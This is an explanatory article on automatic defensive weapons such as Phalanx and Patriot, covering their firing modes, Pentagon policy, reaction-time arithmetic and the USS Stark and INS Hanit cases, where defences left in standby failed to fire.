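# Automatic defensive weapons and the risk of firing at the wrong target

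## Automatic, semi-automatic and standby modes

Automatic defensive weapons are guns, missiles and other devices that can detect an incoming missile, shell, rocket or drone, select it as a target and fire at it without a human order. Militaries put them on warships, around bases and on armoured vehicles to protect against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The best-known example is Phalanx, a rapid-firing ship's gun. It came from the search for a defence against anti-ship missiles that followed the sinking of the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967, and it entered US Navy service in 1980. The US Army fielded Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defence system, in 1984. Both can fire automatically, and both have hit friendly forces. Whether such accidents become more likely as militaries field more of these weapons depends on how the weapons work and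 how their crews set them.

A crew can usually choose among three settings. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it finds and tracks targets and recommends firing, but a person must authorise each engagement. An engagement is a decision to fire at one target, however many rounds or missiles follow. In standby mode, the system or its launcher has power but cannot fire until someone changes its status.

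The Pentagon makes nearly the same division but uses different terms. Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is "operator-supervised" if the operator can still step in and end an engagement, as with a defensive weapon in automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Academic writers prefer to call the human "on the loop" in the supervised case and "in the loop" in the semi-autonomous one, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The Pentagon's definitions may soon change, because in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, through the White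 House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement has seven steps: detect, track, classify, check identity, decide, fire and assess. Patriot and Phalanx can both do the first two without a person. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several launchers. The radar sweeps its sector, and the computer joins successive returns from one object into a track, which is a running record of the object's position and motion. Phalanx combines the same functions in a single mount. The naval blog Naval Gazing describes two antennas under the dome above the gun, one to search for targets and one to follow a chosen target precisely enough to aim the gun. Phalanx usually detects a target at around 6,000 yards (5,500 metres), tracks it precisely at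 4,600 and starts firing at 2,000. The reference site NavWeaps gives longer distances for the later Block 1 version, which ranks the first six threats it detects at about 10,000 yards.

Some tracks are false, meaning that no real object is there. Electromagnetic interference caused one on a Patriot system in 2003, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist who had worked on and off with the system for more than 35 years.

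Classification assigns the track to a type, such as ballistic missile, cruise missile or aircraft. The computer works mainly from what the radar can measure:

- Speed separates a ballistic missile, falling at several times the speed of sound, from an airliner.
- Height, and the rate at which it changes, separates a steep descent from level flight, or from a missile skimming the waves.
- Course shows whether the object will pass by or is heading for the ship or the radar. An anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions, flies towards their source.
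- The radar return gives a rough idea of size, and its Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes, gives the closing speed.

The software labels an object as a given type if these measurements fall within the stored limits for that type. The measurements do not show who owns the object. A friendly jet descending towards a battery can resemble an anti-radiation missile, and in 2003 Patriot classified a British Tornado as one. The measurements can also be wrong. On the original Phalanx, according to Naval Gazing, a helicopter's turning blades could confuse the Doppler processing, making the helicopter seem to approach much faster than it was. A new radar in Block 1 fixed the fault.

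Hawley calls Patriot's engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. He traces part of the problem to their origin. An engineer at the prime contractor told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where little else flies. Patriot works lower down, in air crowded with aircraft of several owners, where it is considerably easier to misclassify a target.

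Knowing an object's type does not establish whether it is friendly. Defenders usually check this with IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends a coded radio query that a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend, though an enemy could relay the query to a genuine friendly aircraft and pass back its reply. A missing answer is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because the object may be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or the wrong code, or a civilian aircraft that cannot answer a military query. IFF can therefore prevent a shot at a friendly aircraft, but it cannot by itself confirm an enemy. If there is time, a Patriot crew can also use information the radar lacks, such as flight plans or reports from air controllers.

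According to a footnote in Naval Gazing, Phalanx skips the IFF check altogether. Official descriptions of the gun are consistent with this claim but don't confirm it. The manufacturer's page, RTX's *Last line of defense*, lists the gun's functions as search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. A US military page, GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, has a similar list that ends with "cease fire". Neither list includes identification, although an IFF check could be part of "threat evaluation". The gun's design history gives the claim some support. According to NavWeaps, the original version and the first Block 1 versions had no link to a ship self-defence system, so an IFF reply received elsewhere on the ship had no obvious route into the gun's computer. Block 1A added a basic link in the 1990s, so the claim is less certain for newer guns.

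The Navy may have chosen this design because anti-ship missiles carry no transponder and it wanted a last defence that would work without help from the rest of the ship. As a result, the safety of a friendly aircraft near the gun depends on the aircraft's flight path, the gun's setting and the operator. The current Block 1B version gives the operator more information through control stations and an infrared camera for identifying a target by sight before firing.

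Up to this point the machine does much the same work in semi-automatic and automatic mode. The settings diverge at the decision to fire.

| Setting | What the machine does | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | Holds fire; Patriot's radar and computer can go on tracking and classifying | Changes the status when firing may become necessary | No shot |
| Semi-automatic | Tracks, classifies and recommends firing | Authorises or refuses each engagement | No shot |
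| Automatic | Tracks, classifies and fires at whatever meets the criteria | Watches, and can halt the engagement | The weapon fires |

The last column matters most because, when the operator is distracted, confused or absent, the weapon won't fire in semi-automatic mode but can in automatic mode. Hawley adds that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence the engagement logic short of stopping it.

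Phalanx can also fire either autonomously or under manual command, according to *Phalanx CIWS* in the trade publication Defense Industry Daily. In automatic operation, the crew keeps a manual override. A single mount can use both modes at once. When an operator uses a Block 1B gun against small boats, the gun fires in bursts of 50 rounds with a pause to check the result, while its search radar keeps scanning for missiles and the system stays ready to shoot them down automatically. Patriot can also be set to automatic mode for ballistic missiles in particular. In that setting, an aircraft misclassified as a missile also loses the protection of a human decision.

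Standby can be deceptive because it may apply to only part of a system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Hawley reports, Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the control system in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each track before anything could fire. But the first launcher made ready would engage any track that already met the criteria, so an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire. One such order led to one of the war's fratricides (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces). Phalanx is simpler because everything is in one mount. The Phalanx gun aboard the frigate USS Stark was on standby in 1987 and did not engage the two missiles that hit the ship.

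Once Phalanx fires, its tracking antenna follows the outgoing bullets as well as the target. The computer calculates how close the bullets will pass and corrects the aim to bring that distance to zero. The system then assesses whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire. The operator has only moments to interrupt using the override. A Patriot operator has slightly longer, because he can abort the missile in flight. Near the end of its flight, a PAC-3, Patriot's newer type of interceptor, turns on its own seeker and steers to collide with what the seeker finds, which may not be the intended target. Afterwards the radar shows whether the track has survived, and in semi-automatic mode a person must authorise any further engagement.

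### Families of defensive weapons

Close-in guns such as Phalanx are the oldest large family of automatic defensive weapons. By early 2007 the manufacturer had built about 900 Phalanx systems for 22 navies. Phalanx can fire without an order, and so can SeaRAM, a variant that keeps the radar and control system but replaces the gun with a launcher for eleven short-range missiles.

Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, and connects their main radar to longer-range missiles. Its crews can choose settings ranging from manual control to automatic fire at tracks that meet conditions the crew entered in advance. Patriot is a comparable land-based system for defending against aircraft and ballistic missiles, and can also fire without an order.

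In 2004 the US Army asked for a defence against the rockets and mortar shells falling on its camps in Iraq, and received a trailer-mounted Phalanx linked to radars that detect shells in flight. This system, C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air, rather than solid darts, which would land on people's houses. According to NavWeaps, the network automatically authorises the gun to fire when it detects an incoming round, although a commander can also require an operator's consent. Israel's Iron Dome uses interceptor missiles against longer-range rockets.

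Active protection systems defend tanks much as Phalanx defends ships. Small radars on the hull detect an incoming anti-tank rocket or missile, and a launcher fires a blast of pellets or a small projectile at it from very close range. This happens too quickly for a person to approve, so once the crew has switched the systems on, they fire without waiting for an order.

Counter-drone weapons are the most varied group and include guns, missiles, lasers, jammers and drones that ram other drones. Many require an operator to approve each target, and some offer an automatic mode.

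In all these families, a weapon may be able to do more than its owners allow. Just Security gives an example from outside air defence, the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as a weapon that an operator merely supervises, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. A list of weapons with an automatic mode therefore gives only an upper limit on how many are using it on a given day.

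### What counts as an unintended engagement

The Department of Defense directive defines an unintended engagement as any use of force against people or objects that the commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The definition also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive's first version, issued in 2012 and described at the time in FAS's *weapons autonomy*, covered only force that resulted in damage. The 2023 wording drops that condition, so a missile that narrowly misses a friendly aircraft now counts.

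Fratricide and unintended engagements overlap, but they are not the same. A gun that fires at an airliner by mistake causes an unintended engagement but no fratricide. It is harder to say whether all fratricide is unintended. Suppose an officer orders a missile fired at an allied aircraft that he believes is an enemy's. He meant to hit that aircraft but not an ally, and the directive's wording doesn't settle whether the engagement counts as unintended. It makes more sense to go by what he believed he was attacking. Otherwise the same mistaken shootdown would count as unintended in automatic mode but intended in semi-automatic mode, and comparing the two would always make automatic mode look worse.

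The definition excludes lawful collateral damage, since it covers only damage beyond the permitted level. A malfunction can cause an unintended engagement, but a gun can also break down without hitting anyone, and a friendly aircraft can meet the firing criteria while every component works as designed. The directive uses "failure" to mean much more than a broken part, including human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The department also accepts that some risk will remain, because it could remove the risk entirely only by never firing.

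A harder case is a gun that hits an incoming missile whose debris then kills a bystander. The first part of the definition does not apply, because the crew meant to destroy the missile and the gun fired at it. The death is collateral damage, which would make the event an unintended engagement only if it went beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allowed. One death from the wreckage of a missile that was about to hit a crowded base would probably not exceed those limits, but it would if the rules had forbidden firing over that neighbourhood. Because a count of unintended engagements leaves out bystanders killed within those limits, harm to civilians from defensive fire needs to be counted separately.

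Read strictly, the definition of an unintended engagement does not cover an interceptor that is launched at a false track and finds nothing, because it has not used force against any person or object. If the interceptor's seeker finds a friendly aircraft, the same launch becomes an unintended engagement, although the system made the same error in both cases.

### The argument in four premises

For an automatic weapon to hit the wrong target, the automatic mode must be on, a friendly or civilian object must come within reach and trigger the weapon, and the supervisor, the person who watches the system and can stop it, must fail to do so. An exposure is any occasion on which a friendly or civilian object could be wrongly engaged, such as one flight past one battery. In an invented example, if the automatic mode is on during half of all exposures, the system wrongly starts an engagement in one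 of every 10,000 of those, and supervisors miss half of these errors, then one exposure in 40,000 ends in a wrong engagement. Twice as many exposures would bring twice as many accidents on average if the three rates stayed the same, but much of the dispute is about whether they do.

The argument concludes that fielding more automatic defensive weapons will bring more unintended engagements. Its premises are these:

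1. Forces that fear losses leave the automatic mode on.
2. In automatic mode, the system sometimes treats a friendly or civilian object, or a false track, as a threat and begins to engage it.
3. Supervisors often fail to stop such an engagement in time.
4. Additional systems create additional exposures, and the risk in each exposure does not fall by enough to cancel the increase.

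## Why crews leave the automatic mode on

Crews leave defensive weapons in automatic mode mainly because they may have only seconds to stop a missile. A large attack can also bring more missiles than people can approve one by one. Attacks are so rare and sudden that a crew cannot count on switching the automatic mode on in time.

### Seconds to decide

The early Phalanx detects a missile at 6,000 yards, tracks it precisely at 4,600 and opens fire at 2,000. According to Naval Gazing, the whole system takes about three seconds to react to a new target. Dividing the distances by the missile's speed gives a rough estimate of the time available at each stage, whether the missile flies at 300 metres a second (slightly slower than sound) or 700 (about twice the speed of sound).

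| Stage | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to precise tracking | 4.3 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Precise tracking to firing range | 7.9 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Total from detection to firing range | 12.2 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| Firing range to the ship | 6.1 seconds | 2.6 seconds |

In semi-automatic mode, the operator has to approve the shot before the missile comes within firing range, or the gun is less likely to hit it. After the gun's three seconds, the operator has about nine seconds against the slower missile and about two against the faster one. In that time he must notice the alert, look at the track, consider whether it could be a friendly aircraft and press a button. An attentive operator might manage this in nine seconds but is unlikely to in two.

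Late approval is dangerous because the gun has to destroy the missile well before it arrives, or wreckage and burning fuel will still hit the ship. Naval Gazing reports that the original specification set a minimum distance of 230 yards. That leaves 1,770 yards in which to shoot, which the slower missile crosses in 5.4 seconds and the faster one in 2.3. If approval comes two seconds late, the gun loses over a third of its firing time against the slower missile and almost nine-tenths against the faster one.

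Newer versions of the Phalanx give the crew more time. At the 10,000-yard detection range given for Block 1, the time from detection to firing range doubles to about 24 seconds for the slower missile and 10 for the faster one. The ship's other radars may give earlier warning. So a person could sometimes approve a shot in time, but not if the missile is fast and the ship detects it late.

Tank crews have far less time. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites an estimate of how reaction time limits active protection systems. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from within 10 metres. All 17 models in the survey can complete an engagement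 without human approval.

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) apply the same reasoning to supervised defensive weapons in general, arguing that people physically cannot approve each engagement and still defend effectively. This is clearly true for tanks, but for ships it depends on the missile and how early the crew detects it.

### Many threats at once

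In a saturation attack, the enemy sends more missiles, shells or drones at once than the defence can handle. One limit is the crew's time. Suppose several missiles flying at 300 metres a second reach detection range together, leaving nine seconds to approve shots. An operator who needs five seconds to check and approve each target can approve only one in time, because the second approval would come a second too late.

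The gun also limits how many missiles a ship can stop. The early Phalanx fired 3,000 rounds a minute from a 980-round magazine, so it had to reload after about 20 seconds of firing. Naval Gazing estimates that this was enough for about five targets, or roughly four seconds each. If two of the slower missiles arrived together, then after engaging the first, the gun would have little more than a second to fire at the other. Automatic mode cannot remove this limit, but it avoids losing firing time while the crew decides.

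Larger systems gain more from automatic mode because they can engage many targets at once. According to SIPRI, Russia's S-400 air defence system can reportedly engage more than 36. An operator who approved one target every five seconds would need three minutes to approve 36.

Hawley criticises the way the Army used Patriot's automatic mode, but he thinks defending against large numbers of ballistic missiles clearly requires a high level of automation. He also warns that operators can be "too closely on-the-loop", meaning that they distrust the automation and give it too little freedom to act. Other missiles keep coming while they hold it back to check one track, so the crew suffers the delays of semi-automatic mode even though the weapon is in automatic mode. However, the same checks might catch an engagement of a friendly aircraft.

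### A setting for the whole watch

Even an operator who could approve a shot in nine seconds would have to be at the console and alert when the missile appeared, and missile attacks are rare. Phalanx had been in US service for 44 years before it first shot down a hostile missile, in 2024. According to Naval Gazing, ships carrying it had come under missile fire only a handful of times before then. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the Patriot crews' problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

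The destroyer USS Carney had a similar experience on 19 October 2023, when the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, launched drones and missiles over the Red Sea. The ship had deployed only three weeks earlier. The U.S. Navy describes a routine day until about 4 p.m., when a loudspeaker announcement told sailors to clear the open decks. A radar technician in the sleeping quarters recalled never having heard that order before. Over the next ten hours, the ship shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles, according to another Navy account.

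A crew could keep a weapon in semi-automatic mode and switch to automatic when an attack begins. But if switching takes five seconds, it uses more than half of the nine seconds available against the slower missile. People also lose track of which mode a weapon is in. Before one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Hawley writes, the officer directing the batteries did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Leaving a weapon in standby creates the risk that it won't fire at a real attack, as happened on USS Stark in 1987.

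Commanders therefore tend to choose a mode for a whole watch, based on the threat they expect, instead of for each target. Crews then use most of their judgement in choosing the settings. According to SIPRI, for example, a Phalanx crew can adjust the range of speeds at which the gun will engage an object heading for the ship. Air defence crews also enter the routes of civilian and friendly aircraft to define where the system can fire safely.

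Crews can make preparations like these hours ahead. In the six to nine hours before the destroyer USS Stockdale sailed into danger in the Red Sea, its crew used analysis from shore at least three times to adjust the ship's radar and tactics. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, deputy head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East, described this in Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025). He did not mention firing modes, but a crew could review those at the same time.

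When a crew leaves the automatic mode on, it applies to everything that flies past. A four-hour watch lasts 14,400 seconds, and a single missile may take up fewer than 20 of them. For the rest of the watch, the mode offers no immediate benefit, but it risks firing at each friendly or civilian aircraft that comes within range.

### How many countries have automatic modes

At least 30 countries had supervised automatic defences in use or in development in 2015, according to Scharre and Horowitz. Phalanx alone was in service with 25 navies. SIPRI's survey two years later found automatic air defence systems in at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. The two counts are not directly comparable because SIPRI included a much broader category of radar-and-computer air defences, including a Soviet missile system from 1957, while Scharre and Horowitz counted weapons with a supervised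 automatic mode. Both counts are about a decade old and leave out the counter-drone weapons that militaries have bought since.

It is harder to find out how often crews turn the mode on. SIPRI found too little public information to compare countries' rules. It assumes that close-in weapons normally run in automatic mode under supervision, because they are the last line of defence. It says the choice for Patriot and Iron Dome depends on the threat and the circumstances. One of the few pieces of direct evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired two missiles at the battleship USS Missouri. The missiles did not come close enough to trigger the ship's Phalanx, but according to Naval Gazing, later analysis showed that the Phalanx was tracking and would have engaged a real threat. This suggests the crew had left the automatic mode on.

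US policy explicitly allows this use of automatic mode. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive permitted supervised automatic weapons to defend crewed vehicles, ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they did not select people as targets. The 2023 version exempts such defences from the senior-level review required for some other autonomous weapons and also covers the defence of drones and robotic vehicles, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). There has been little opposition. Even PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns on autonomous weapons, acknowledges in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that Phalanx and the similar Dutch Goalkeeper have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns.

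### USS Gravely

Phalanx shot down its first hostile missile, fired by the Houthis, off Yemen. CENTCOM (2024) announced that the Houthis fired one anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea at about 11:30 p.m. local time on 30 January 2024. The destroyer USS Gravely shot it down without injuries or damage, but the announcement did not name the weapon used. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, reported for CNN that the ship used its Phalanx after the missile came within about a mile. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Military Times, 2024) reported that a senior defence official confirmed the use of Phalanx and gave the distance as less than a nautical mile.

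Houthi cruise missiles may fly at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, or just over 300 metres a second, according to *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024). At that speed, a missile one nautical mile away is about six seconds from the ship. That distance (2,025 yards) is almost exactly the range at which the early Phalanx opened fire, so the gun may have worked as designed.

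The missile got surprisingly close. Officials told CNN that destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, which would leave over 40 seconds before impact at the same speed. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told Military Times that the missile may have flown too low for the ship to detect it early. Because the Earth curves, a radar 20 metres above the water can't detect an object flying at five metres until it is about 28 kilometres away, or 90 seconds' flight for such a missile. The ship may also have fired other weapons and missed. The Navy has not explained what happened.

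No public account establishes which mode the gun was in. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reports that an official declined to discuss how the ship had shot down the missile. News reports call Phalanx "automated", which describes what the gun can do, not how the crew had set it. Automatic mode seems likely, given the short time available and SIPRI's assumption about normal practice. But if the crew had followed the missile from farther away, an operator could have ordered the gun to fire.

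It is also unclear whether the missile was aimed at the ship, since CENTCOM did not say (The Maritime Executive, *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer*, 2024). If the gun fired automatically, the missile's predicted path probably led to the ship, because that is one of the gun's criteria. The case is therefore good evidence that a ship needs its last layer of defence ready, but weaker evidence that the gun must fire without an order.

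### Which threats need automatic fire

Other engagements in the Red Sea suggest that people can decide very quickly. Cooper told CBS, in an interview quoted by The Palestine Chronicle, that a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile takes about 75 seconds from launch to impact and that a destroyer's captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot it down. He puts the missile's speed at about five times the speed of sound in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. According to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*, four American warships had shot down more than a dozen of these missiles by the time of the interview, and crews choose within seconds whether to engage and with which weapon.

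The captain thus had about as much time to decide whether to fire at a Mach 5 missile as a Phalanx operator would have with a much slower one detected at 6,000 yards. How far away the crew detects a missile matters as much as how fast it flies. It also helped that these crews knew the Houthis were attacking ships and, up to early 2024, mostly faced one or two targets at a time. Hawley argues that, for Patriot, the details of engaging a ballistic missile are too complex and too fast for direct human control. Both accounts can be true if a person decides to engage and the computer handles the rest, but even that arrangement would fail if dozens of missiles arrived together.

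Slow drones leave crews much more time. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres a second would take 73 seconds to get from Phalanx's early detection range to its firing range, and another 37 to reach the ship. USS Carney shot down an average of one target every half hour during its ten-hour engagement, although some may have come in groups. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that Pentagon policy does not require a person to authorise each engagement, although Colonel Marc Pelini, an official in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said in 2021 that it did.

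Large numbers of drones could still overwhelm a crew that approves each shot. *Countering the Swarm* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that massed Chinese drones could overwhelm American forces in a war over Taiwan. It recommends developing more autonomous defences and buying them in large numbers. That risk is a reason to switch to automatic mode during a mass attack, but a force that sees only occasional drones has little reason to leave it on all day.

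Aircraft usually leave crews the most time to decide, unless they appear suddenly at low altitude. A jet flying at 250 metres a second takes nearly seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres, which is long enough to check flight plans and call air controllers. SIPRI reports that Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defending their own ship against anti-ship cruise missiles. The US Army was once similarly cautious with Patriot. Early studies that Hawley worked on supported the view that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the first guidance was not to use the mode at all. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley attributes the Army's later reliance on automatic mode to overconfidence after that war, not to fear of losses.

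## Fear of being hit and fear of hitting the wrong target

A crew may fear that a missile will hit the ship, which is a reason to leave the gun in automatic mode, or that the gun will hit a friendly helicopter or an airliner, which is a reason to keep it in standby. The argument's first premise, that forces that fear losses leave the automatic mode on, accounts for only the first fear. The frigate USS Stark in 1987 and the Israeli corvette INS Hanit in 2006 were both hit by missiles while their automatic defences were in standby or off. Naval officers cited the danger to friendly aircraft as a reason in both cases.

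### Two kinds of risk aversion

A military's culture consists of the habits and beliefs about how to act that its members learn from one another. Doctrine, staffing, training and recent experience can shape a culture, but each can also affect a crew's choices directly. A culture is risk-averse towards an outcome if its members will accept more expected harm overall to make that outcome less likely. For example, a force is risk-averse towards losing its own people if it would accept two expected deaths among bystanders to prevent one in its ranks. Economists instead call someone risk-averse if they prefer a sure result to a gamble with the same average.

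Predicting which mode a risk-averse force will choose requires knowing whether it fears being hit more than hitting the wrong target. Militaries do fear hitting the wrong target. Lewis (2018), writing for the American research organisation CNA, observes that campaign groups worry most about civilian casualties from autonomous weapons, while military leaders also worry about friendly fire.

The two fears overlap in fratricide, because a force that kills one of its own pilots both suffers a loss and hits the wrong target. A commander who cared only about his own side would still have a reason to avoid automatic mode when friendly aircraft were nearby, but much less reason if the only other aircraft were foreign airliners.

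### A rule for choosing the mode

A simple rule puts the two fears together. A force should prefer automatic mode to standby when:

(chance of attack × losses it would prevent × weight on those losses) > (chance of a wrong shot × harm done × weight on that harm)

Both chances cover the same period, such as one patrol. The losses counted are only those that automatic mode would prevent and standby would not, and the chance of a wrong shot is only the extra chance that automatic mode adds. A weight of 1 means that the force counts each death equally. The same rule can compare automatic with semi-automatic mode, but automatic mode then prevents fewer additional losses, and almost none if an operator has plenty of time to approve a shot.

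As a hypothetical example, suppose the chance of a missile attack during a patrol is 1 in 1,000, and automatic mode would save 20 lives on average in such an attack. Suppose also that automatic mode has a 1 in 500 chance per patrol of firing at the wrong target, which would kill five people on average. If all deaths count equally, automatic mode prevents 0.02 expected deaths per patrol and causes 0.01.

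| Weight on own losses | Weight on wrong-shot deaths | Weighted losses prevented | Weighted harm done | Preferred mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Automatic |
| 1 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Standby |
| 3 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | Automatic |
| 3 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Automatic |

The danger is the same in every row, but tripling the weight on wrong-shot deaths alone reverses the choice. Tripling the weight on the force's own deaths as well restores the original choice, because only the ratio between the two weights matters. With these numbers, standby is the better choice once a wrong-shot death counts more than twice as much as a death in the force.

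A weapon's setting is therefore weak evidence of what its crew fears, because a crew may leave a gun in standby out of fear of a wrong shot or just because nobody expects an attack. If the commander thinks the chance of attack is only 1 in 10,000, the losses prevented fall to 0.002, and he should choose standby even if he weights wrong-shot deaths and his own side's deaths equally. If he puts the chance at 1 in 50, the losses prevented rise to 0.4, and he would choose standby only if he weighted wrong-shot deaths more than 40 times as heavily as his own side's.

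### USS Stark

During the Iran-Iraq War, both countries attacked ships in the Persian Gulf. By the end of 1987, Iraq had made 283 such attacks and Iran 168, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *No Higher Honor*. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. Stark's crew fired no weapons and launched no decoys.

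Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has released with heavy redactions. Its findings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:50 p.m. | The Phalanx operator leaves the control room to go to the toilet. |
| 9:03 | The fighter is 43 nautical miles away. A radar operator asks to radio a warning, but the tactical action officer, who is running the control room, tells him to wait. |
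| 9:05 | The fighter turns towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles. Nobody in the control room notices. |
| 9:07 | The pilot fires the first missile. The tactical action officer notices the turn and sends for the captain. |
| 9:08 | The pilot fires the second missile. The crew radio two warnings to him and arm the decoy launchers. |
| 9:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart. |

Phalanx was in standby throughout, and nobody switched it even to its manual air-defence mode. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon at 9:07 but at first took it for something on the surface. When he reported an incoming missile two minutes later, the message did not reach the tactical action officer, but a gun in automatic mode would not have depended on his report.

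Phalanx might still have failed. A badly connected wire had made it intermittently fail one of its routine tests, and the fault was still there when the ship sailed. The crew also never turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire. But the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Sharp concluded the combat system as a whole could have defended the ship "if properly employed", and that he blamed serious command deficiencies.

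The public findings do not explain why Phalanx was in standby, and the Navy blacked out Sharp's opinions. The best-known explanation comes from the ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, who spoke to reporters three days after the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reports that he said the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. Naval Gazing gives a similar reason for the standby setting.

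Brindel's account of that evening conflicts with the inquiry's findings on two points. He said the crew were switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile hit, but Sharp found that the gun never left standby. Brindel also said he was in the command centre during the attack, but Sharp found that he was in his cabin until the first missile hit. The U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, compared the Navy and congressional inquiries and gives a third version, in which the crew put the gun into standby at about 9:08. Brindel's explanation of the ship's normal practice may still be right, but it doesn't explain why the gun was not even in manual mode.

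The crew may also have had a middle course. A source told the Los Angeles Times (*Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*) that a crew could program Phalanx in any mode to look only for certain things, such as objects moving at the speed of a rocket. This would have reduced the danger to slow aircraft while leaving the gun ready for missiles. Pentagon officials would not discuss whether the crew had kept the gun in manual mode because they couldn't program it to tell targets apart.

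The Navy told captains in its written orders that they had a responsibility to protect their ships, and added: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Briefers had told the crew that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The fleet had also warned that Iraqi aircraft were flying the kind of route they used to attack ships, and two did so that morning. But Brindel told reporters that the rules in force treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly unless they showed hostile intent. The tactical action officer assumed the fighter would fly past.

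Other explanations involve the crew's state of readiness. The captain and the officers on watch disagreed about which alert level was in force. The crew had not fired Phalanx since 22 March, partly because they wrongly believed that practice firing was allowed only in approved gunnery areas. On this evidence, fear of a wrong shot probably helped to keep the gun out of automatic mode on ordinary days. On the night of the attack, the operator was absent and the officers did not expect to be a target, which may have mattered just as much.

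### INS Hanit

A cross-border raid by the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah started a war with Israel on 12 July 2006. Two days later, an anti-ship missile hit the Israeli warship Hanit some ten miles off the Lebanese coast and killed four sailors. The ship carried 64 Barak missiles and a Phalanx gun to shoot down incoming missiles, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2006).

Greenberg reported in *Inquiry*, for the Israeli news site Ynet, that the ship had a system that could automatically intercept any approaching missile or aircraft. The Israeli navy first explained that it had left the system off because it could have endangered the many Israeli aircraft operating in the area. Navy sources added that they would have switched it on if they had known that Hezbollah had such missiles.

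A fuller investigation under Nir Maor, a reserve officer, put more weight on discipline aboard the ship and the navy's view of the threat. According to The Jerusalem Post, an officer had deactivated the Barak system about an hour before the attack and had not told the captain. Opall-Rome reported in *Israel Navy Faults Humans, Not Technology, for Ship Attack* that the Phalanx gun and the decoy launcher were working but in standby. Military intelligence said it had told the navy in 2003 about Hezbollah's missiles. On the morning of the attack, one officer had a "gut feeling" and raised the possibility of a missile attack, but senior officers dismissed it as imaginary. The head of the navy, David Ben Bashat, said the officer had switched the defences off because of the general belief that there was no missile threat.

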